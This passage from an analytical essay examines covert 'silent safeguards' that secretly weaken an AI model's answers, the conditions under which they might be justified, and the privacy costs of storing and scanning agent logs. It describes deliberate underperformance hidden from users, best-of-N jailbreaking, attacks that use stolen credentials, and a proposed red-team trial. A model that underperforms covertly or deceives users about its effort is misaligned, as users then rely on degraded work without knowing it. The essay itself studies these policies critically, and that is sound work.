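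Suppose the user asks the agent to make a training program run faster, and the overseer has weakened the agent so that it finds only the least useful changes. Everything the agent says when it presents these changes may be true, but the user will naturally assume they are the best it could find. The user may then buy more computers because the program seems impossible to speed up further.

Sending the job to a weaker model without telling the user falls between these cases. The weaker model does as well as it can, and the user is wrong only about which model did the work. With deliberate weakening, the overseer makes the agent perform below its ability because of what the user asked for. Lambert called a model that does this without telling the user "categorically misaligned", because it no longer serves the person using it. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* compares it with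 scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own goal, except that here the company chooses the goal.

Anthropic might answer that it never promised every user the model's best answers. Companies often change their products in ways that make some answers worse, and Goldman notes that developers had complained earlier in 2026 about unannounced changes to Claude Code. Those changes may have been wrong too. But users can compare experiences and complain together when a change affects everyone, whereas the few people a company singles out for a weakened model will hear from colleagues that the product works fine.

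Deliberately weakening a model in one subject may also affect it in other ways. Early prototypes of Anthropic's safeguard made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, in a way the company took as a sign of apparent distress. It reported that the version it launched did not increase such signs.

A pretended effort might still be justified in an emergency. If a thief's agent has obtained a hospital's password and is copying patients' records, the overseer could feed it invented records for an hour while the hospital changes its passwords. This would deceive the thief to protect people in immediate danger. The overseer has specific evidence, and the deception soon ends. The hidden cameras in *López Ribalda* met similar conditions, although they watched the cashiers without interfering with their work. Anthropic's classifier reacted to the subject of a request, which is much weaker evidence of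 wrongdoing.

### Conditions for a silent intervention

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* ends with Fable 5's answer about the policy. The answer proposes firm limits on scope, independent audits and, ideally, a way for verified legitimate users to learn about individual cases. Fable had searched the web for articles on the controversy, so its answer carries no independent authority, but the proposals are worth considering on their merits. The rules for secret surveillance offer two possible additions, a time limit and a duty to tell people afterwards.

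An intervention can affect little traffic and still not be narrow in scope. The overseer should publish a list of the activities it targets, precise enough for most users to tell whether their work is on it. Many safety researchers couldn't tell whether "frontier LLM development" covers their work, because they train and take apart models themselves. The overseer should also limit what it does in secret. It might be allowed to pause an agent without explanation, for example, but not to weaken an answer that the user will rely on.

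Anthropic said it chose invisible safeguards partly because robust visible ones take time to build and it wanted to release Fable quickly. That reason could justify hiding the safeguards only until visible ones were ready, so a time limit would have been appropriate. An overseer could set an end date in advance and be required to give new reasons for any extension.

Telling users about an intervention later protects honest users and still denies attackers quick feedback. If each attempt depends on the result of the one before, and the overseer waits a week to reveal each result, 100 attempts take nearly two years. Attackers could shorten this by making many attempts at once from different accounts, so delay only slows them down. Delay can also harm honest users who act on the agent's work before the notice arrives. A programmer, for example, may put an agent's code into a product within an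 hour. The overseer should therefore notify users before they are likely to act on the work, and refuse openly where that is impossible.

Users can't check a hidden intervention, but an independent auditor could examine a random sample of the affected requests and publish how many the overseer had flagged correctly, without revealing how the classifier works. The auditor should also look at unaffected requests on the same subjects, to see whether the overseer goes easier on its partners than on its rivals. The audit matters most when the overseer profits from the intervention, as Anthropic would if competitors built worse models.

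In its original passage on the safeguard, Anthropic described the subject and estimated the traffic. It set no end date, didn't promise to notify the people affected later, and mentioned no outside audit. It therefore partly met the first condition and did nothing to meet the others. Users who had paid for answers would also have had a fair claim to a refund. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* notes their worry that they had spent money on a model that didn't do what they expected.

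### Testing whether silence protects anyone

These conditions are worth meeting only if hiding an intervention stops more misuse than an open refusal would. An overseer could test this by hiring skilled testers to try to get forbidden help from the same model and randomly assigning them to three groups. One group would be told of each block immediately, another would be told a week later, and the third would receive weakened answers without being told. All the testers should know the published rule, because real attackers can read it.

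The researchers should measure how much useful help each group got, how long it took to get it, and whether testers in the third group realised that the model's answers were being weakened. Counting blocked requests would not be enough, because a weakened answer might still give an expert most of what they needed, while a tester who was openly blocked might give up.

The comparison also needs honest users who work on similar but permitted tasks under the same safeguards. Researchers would record how much time these users lost to mistaken interventions and how often they relied on a bad answer. To test Anthropic's claim about precision, researchers should make the silent safeguard as narrow as the company thinks a silent one can be, and the visible safeguard as broad as it thinks a visible one must be.

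Testing whether a silent safeguard works better than a visible one would take many attempts. If testers defeated a visible safeguard in 20 per cent of attempts and a silent one in 10 per cent, researchers would need about 200 independent attempts in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With a smaller trial, the overseer could miss a real benefit or mistake a lucky result for proof.

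Anthropic could provide some evidence sooner from the three days in June when its silent safeguard was running. If it still has the records, an outside reviewer could count how many of the affected requests really concerned frontier development, run the current classifier on the same traffic, and compare the errors. That would test the claim that the silent version made fewer mistakes. It would not show whether the safeguard slowed anyone down, because a company determined to build a rival model is unlikely to have changed its plans in that time.

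## What monitoring costs in privacy and trust

Even a monitor that made no mistakes would have to read the work of people who had done nothing wrong. Some would object even if nobody ever stopped their agent, and others might stop giving the agent certain jobs. How much this matters depends on what the monitor records, who can read the record, and what people do once they know it exists.

### What an agent's log contains

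Suppose a payroll clerk asks a chatbot how sick pay affects a tax code. The log holds her question and the answer. If she instead asks an agent to find out why three colleagues were underpaid, it may open the salary file, search her inbox, and read a message in which one of them explains that he missed work for chemotherapy. It may also find the payroll system's password in a configuration file and use it to log in. The log would then hold the salaries, the message and the password, all of which reveal more than her request does.

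A model can only work on material that software sends to it, so whatever the agent reads becomes part of the model's input. If a developer keeps all "prompts and outputs", it keeps the salary file and the colleague's message along with the clerk's words. Designers can keep some things out of the input, for example by having a separate program enter the password, but not a file the agent has to read to do the job.

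The clerk may have accepted monitoring when she took the job, but her colleague never agreed to let an AI company store news of his illness. Nobody could easily have asked him, because neither the clerk nor the overseer knew in advance which messages the agent would open.

Agents' records can also be kept longer than ordinary ones. Some businesses have a zero data retention agreement, under which the developer deletes prompts and outputs after processing them. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, these agreements do not cover several services that agents rely on. Code that an agent runs on Anthropic's servers can leave data there for up to 30 days, and transcripts from agents that Anthropic hosts remain until the customer deletes them. Anthropic also offers a Compliance API, which lets organisations retrieve records of how their staff use Claude. Records available through it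 of sessions that Claude Code and the office agent Cowork run on employees' own machines are stored for six years by default, unless a zero-retention agreement applies.

### Whether a machine can invade privacy

Almost no one will ever open most of these records. If only a program reads them, whether the clerk and her colleague lose any privacy depends on what privacy is.

On the access account, people lose privacy only when somebody looks. Macnish defends this account with the example of a diary left behind in a café. If a stranger returns it unread, the owner has lost control of it for a while, but the stranger has learned nothing, so Macnish thinks the owner has lost no privacy. Richard Posner, then a US federal appeals judge, made a similar argument in the *Washington Post* in 2005 about intelligence agencies that search huge volumes of data by computer. He argued that a computer is not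 a sentient being, and that its sifting keeps most private material away from human readers.

On the control account, people have privacy when they can decide who learns about them, an idea often traced to Alan Westin's 1967 book *Privacy and Freedom*. The owner of the diary therefore lost privacy as soon as the stranger could read it. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson objected in 1975 that if her neighbour invented a device that sees through walls, she would lose control over who could look at her, but he would not violate her right to privacy until he used it on her.

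Defenders of the control account can answer that she would probably start getting changed in the cellar as soon as she heard about the device, so the neighbour would already have changed how she lives in her own house. Macnish can accept that this is a harm but deny that it is a loss of privacy, since people can fear being watched when nobody is watching them. On his account, one can still object to a vast store of unread logs, but only on grounds of fear, risk or power.

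The two accounts nearly agree that a user keeps their privacy when an overseer scans a session and deletes it at once. Nobody has looked at the session, which is what matters on the access account. Nor will anyone be able to, which is what matters on the control account, provided the overseer doesn't quietly change the program. The accounts differ when sessions are stored. If a developer keeps a session for 30 days and its staff could open it, the user has already lost some privacy on the control account, even if no one ever opens it, but on the access account the user has only risked losing privacy.

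The competing philosophical views agree again once the monitor raises an alarm. An alert that a named employee may be working on a biological weapon gives its recipient damaging information about that person, which may be false, even if no transcript is attached. The views therefore disagree mainly about stored sessions that never raise an alarm, which are the great majority.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

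This dispute arose in practice between Anthropic and its business customers in 2026. When the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, it stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires prompts and outputs to be stored for 30 days on every platform that offers these models. Little changed for individual subscribers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept, but a bank with a zero-retention agreement had to allow storage or do without the new models.

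The people whose sessions would be stored did not make that choice. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains that only an organisation's administrators and owners can change the setting, though other members can see it.

Anthropic's reason was that some misuse is visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will get through. Espionage and extortion campaigns can be spread over many sessions and accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds the problem of stolen credentials. A thief using a firm's access key may send requests that each look ordinary, so the overseer has to notice that the pattern has changed. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) mentions a case from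 Anthropic's threat report, an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

This extends the argument for reading an agent's whole trajectory from one session to a month of sessions. It is a good reason to keep some records, but a weaker one to keep all of them for 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic never argued for that number. An automated attack may be over in an afternoon, and if a spy waits 31 days between steps, no two steps will be in storage together unless the first set off an alarm.

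An overseer could also keep only a danger score for each request and delete the text. That might be enough to catch someone who made 300 near-misses in an hour. It would be much less useful against a new method of attack, because investigators who learned of the method later would have no old requests to reread. Whether full storage is the least intrusive measure that works depends on how often investigators need the old text, and Anthropic's public explanations don't include a figure for that.

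By default, none of Anthropic's staff can read the stored sessions. A small group of approved reviewers can open a session through a controlled route, for example after an automated system has flagged it, and the system records each access in a log they cannot alter. Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless it has been flagged or the law requires the company to keep it.

Anthropic may keep flagged sessions for up to two years, and its documentation applies this exception even to customers with zero-retention agreements. Suppose a firm runs 100,000 sessions a month and the monitor flags one in 1,000. After two years, Anthropic could be holding 2,400 of its sessions. If dangerous use is rare, most of those flags will be false alarms, so the sessions kept longest will mostly belong to people who did nothing wrong.

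### Why regulated firms objected

Many firms accepted the security argument but still couldn't use the models. Adding a company that stores sensitive data meant notifying their own customers and updating contracts. Some must also follow rules on who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug safety reports. Help Net Security observed that the firms objected to who would do the reviewing rather than to review itself, since many already had staff cleared to read such material.

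Their complaint fits the control account better than the access account. Anthropic's assurance that its staff would rarely look was little help to a firm that had promised its clients that outsiders couldn't look.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes a well-known test of AI reasoning, also declined to run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions. Everyone who relies on independent scores, including people who had never used Claude, therefore went without the foundation's verified results for the model.

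Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, quotes Anthropic as acknowledging that its data retention policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". The company also feared losing business if competitors did not adopt the same policy, and OpenAI did not follow. In August, Anthropic announced that approved business customers could use its most capable models with zero retention. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that the company also said it would not impose the retention rule on the latest version of Opus, its less capable line.

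On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that would let customers hold the stored data themselves. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention. That concession fits poorly with Anthropic's original argument, which said that stolen enterprise credentials were hard to detect without watching traffic over time. Big regulated firms' access keys are valuable to thieves, even if the firms themselves are unlikely to misuse the model and already watch their own staff. Anthropic kept its real-time classifiers running on all requests, which gave these customers some protection, but for some months it accepted the gap that the 30-day rule was meant to close.

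### Moving the records to the customer

Under the new system, the customer provides cloud storage and holds the encryption keys. Prompts and outputs are kept there for 30 days, and Anthropic and its cloud partners delete their temporary copies. The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which scans the stored data for signs of serious misuse or of an agent going beyond what its user intended. Jon Turow, who leads Anthropic's work on safeguards for its most advanced models, described the scanning to Metz as occasional 15-minute scans.

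When the software finds a worrying pattern, it creates a report called a Safety Case. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that the report gives a category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. It contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team investigates and reports back to Anthropic. On the Claude Platform, the team has seven days to respond. Anthropic receives an alert and some data about the monitoring, but can't open the conversations.

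Anthropic opened a public beta of the system on 23 November for eligible customers on its own platform, Amazon's cloud and Google's, with Microsoft's to follow. Abdullahi lists several exclusions, including uploaded files, the containers in which agents run code, and sessions of Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for hosting agents. The beta therefore covers firms that run their own agents through Anthropic's standard interface better than firms that have Anthropic run them.

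Software has to decrypt encrypted data to scan it, so Anthropic's systems may be able to read data that its staff can't see. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* criticized both companies in September for not explaining how their software would read data they claimed not to see, or disclosing what exactly counted as unsafe. Neither had published an independent audit. OpenAI was planning a similar system, Private Safety Processing, that would report only a label for the type of activity. Anthropic had also not disclosed how much time its software's analysis covers at once, which matters because a firm could store 30 days of sessions while the software compared only the last two.

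Reports conflict about what the customer's own reviewers can see. Abdullahi writes that they review the flagged transcripts. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) cites documentation that describes the stored records, which may include the model's reasoning, as being in a protected format that the customer's staff can't read directly. Both could be true if the reviewers work from copies the firm keeps elsewhere. Anthropic says that a person adds value by clearing false positives, but a firm without such copies would have little means of identifying them from an alert with a category and a number.

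The system is also weak when the customer is the wrongdoer. Alerting a bank is right if a thief has stolen its access key, but if the people running the account are the attackers, they learn from the alert that the monitor has detected them, and they are asked to investigate themselves. Anthropic would know that an alert had gone out and could still act against the account, but it would have to judge the customer's reply without seeing the evidence. Limiting the system to approved organisations makes this less likely. It also gives the strongest privacy protection to large firms with security departments, while individual subscribers remain under the ordinary rules.

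### A court order for deleted chats

Anthropic's promise to delete data after 30 days has an exception for legal requirements, and a case against OpenAI shows how much such an exception can cover. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI for using its articles without permission. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had erased themselves, because it might contain evidence. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds and lost. Its duty to save new conversations ended that September, but in November the magistrate judge ordered it to give the plaintiffs' lawyers 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

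The users had done nothing to prompt the order, and OpenAI had fought it. Limits on what data may be used for, such as those in European data protection law, bind the organisation that holds the data, but a court can still order that organisation to keep or disclose it for the court's own purposes. On the control account, the users lost privacy when OpenAI could no longer honour their decision to delete their chats. On the access account, they lost it only if someone read the chats and could tell whose they were. Removing names may be enough to anonymise a question about French verbs, but it is less reliable for an agent's log, where a salary file or a chain of emails can identify people by their circumstances.

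Customers with zero-retention agreements were not affected by the order because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve. By September, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had said whether a court could obtain logs on a customer's own servers in a lawsuit against the AI company. A bank that once left no record with the developer, and perhaps kept none itself, now has 30 days of its agents' sessions in its own storage. If the bank itself is sued, the other side may ask for them. Encryption would not protect these records if the bank holds the key and a judge orders it to hand over the contents.

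### Whether people hold back

If people know that someone may read their words later, they may avoid certain subjects, which researchers call a chilling effect. The best-known measurement, *Chilling Effects* by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2016), examined monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, that revealed how widely the agency monitored internet use. Views of the articles then fell by about 20 per cent, and a rising trend turned into a falling one.

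Reading about car bombs on Wikipedia is legal, and most readers presumably had ordinary reasons for it, so the drop in views is evidence that surveillance deters innocent people. However, Penney had only total views, so he couldn't ask people why they had stayed away, and interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news. The readers were also worried about a government that could prosecute them, which is more frightening than a software company that could close their account. An employer may be in between, since it can fire people.

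Workplace studies come closer to the case of an employee with an agent. Ravid, White and colleagues, in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (2022), combined 94 independent samples with a total of 23,461 workers. They found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved performance, with a correlation of −0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Monitored workers were slightly more stressed, with a correlation of 0.11, or about 1 per cent of the variation in stress. This increase appeared whatever form the monitoring took. Workers had better attitudes when employers monitored them openly and less invasively.

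The lack of a performance gain is little help in judging safety monitors, since their purpose is to prevent harm, such as an agent wiping a database, rather than to make employees work faster. The other two results are more useful because they suggest that telling people about monitoring improves how they feel about their employer but may not make the monitoring less stressful. Monitoring an agent also differs from monitoring an employee's keystrokes. The employee might feel less exposed because the record is of the agent's work, or more exposed because it includes everything they asked the agent to do.

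Direct evidence from people who use AI systems is thinner. For *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 Americans who had used general-purpose chatbots for their mental health. Many wrongly believed that the rules protecting conversations with a licensed therapist also covered their chatbot conversations. People who believe this have little reason to hold back. If AI users rarely censor themselves, this misunderstanding could be why, and they might start to hold back if overseers explained their monitoring clearly. The sample is too small to show how common the belief is.

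The firms that turned down Fable 5 are the clearest case of a retention rule changing how people used AI. But their lawyers had read the rule, which individual users seldom do, and their reasons were often contractual, so we can't infer from their decisions whether an employee would hesitate to ask an agent to draft a complaint about her manager.

It can also be good that monitoring makes people hold back, as when a thief gives up on using an agent. A fall in sensitive requests could come from both thieves and people with an embarrassing illness, and Penney's figures could not have been used to tell the two groups apart.

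### Which costs better design removes

An overseer can avoid some of the loss of privacy and still watch for attacks. It can delete unflagged sessions on time, keep passwords out of the model's input, refuse to train models on what it stores, and scan sessions without letting its staff browse them. It can also check a flag a second time before extending storage from 30 days to two years, which would protect innocent users whose sessions are now kept longest because they were flagged by mistake.

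Customer-held storage is different because it shifts much of the developer's work and access to the customer. The customer has to pay for the storage, staff the alert queue and answer any court that wants the records. The law firm keeps its promise to its clients, but the payroll clerk may be worse off. A reviewer at Anthropic would have been a stranger with no interest in her, whereas the security team works for the same employer as the manager she complained about. Her colleague with cancer might also prefer that a stranger, rather than a coworker, learn of his illness. If the protected format keeps the customer's own staff from reading the stored sessions, it protects both of them. That is a good reason to keep it, even though it makes false alarms harder to clear.

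Researchers can't predict from a monitoring system's design how people will behave once they know about it. This is difficult to study because reading the sessions would itself be monitoring. Without reading them, researchers could give employees a list of real but optional errands, such as booking a medical appointment or asking about a colleague's pay, and count which ones they give to the agent and which they do themselves. They would randomly assign employees to an agent whose sessions are scanned and deleted, stored for 30 days by the developer, or stored for 30 days by the employer, and tell each group truthfully which applied.

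If employees handed over half of the sensitive errands when nothing was stored, researchers would need about 390 people per group, each deciding on one such errand, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 40 per cent. Detecting a fall to 45 per cent would take nearly 1,600 per group. The study should run for several months, because people may forget about the monitoring or grow more cautious after a colleague gets into trouble. Researchers should also plant harmless imitations of attacks that unfold slowly over many sessions, and record how many each arrangement catches. A firm needs to know how many more attacks it would catch with 30 days of storage to judge whether the storage is worth the reluctance it causes.

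Researchers would need to separately survey the colleagues whose messages the agents open. Those colleagues can't avoid the monitoring by giving the agent less work, so counting its errands wouldn't show how they react.
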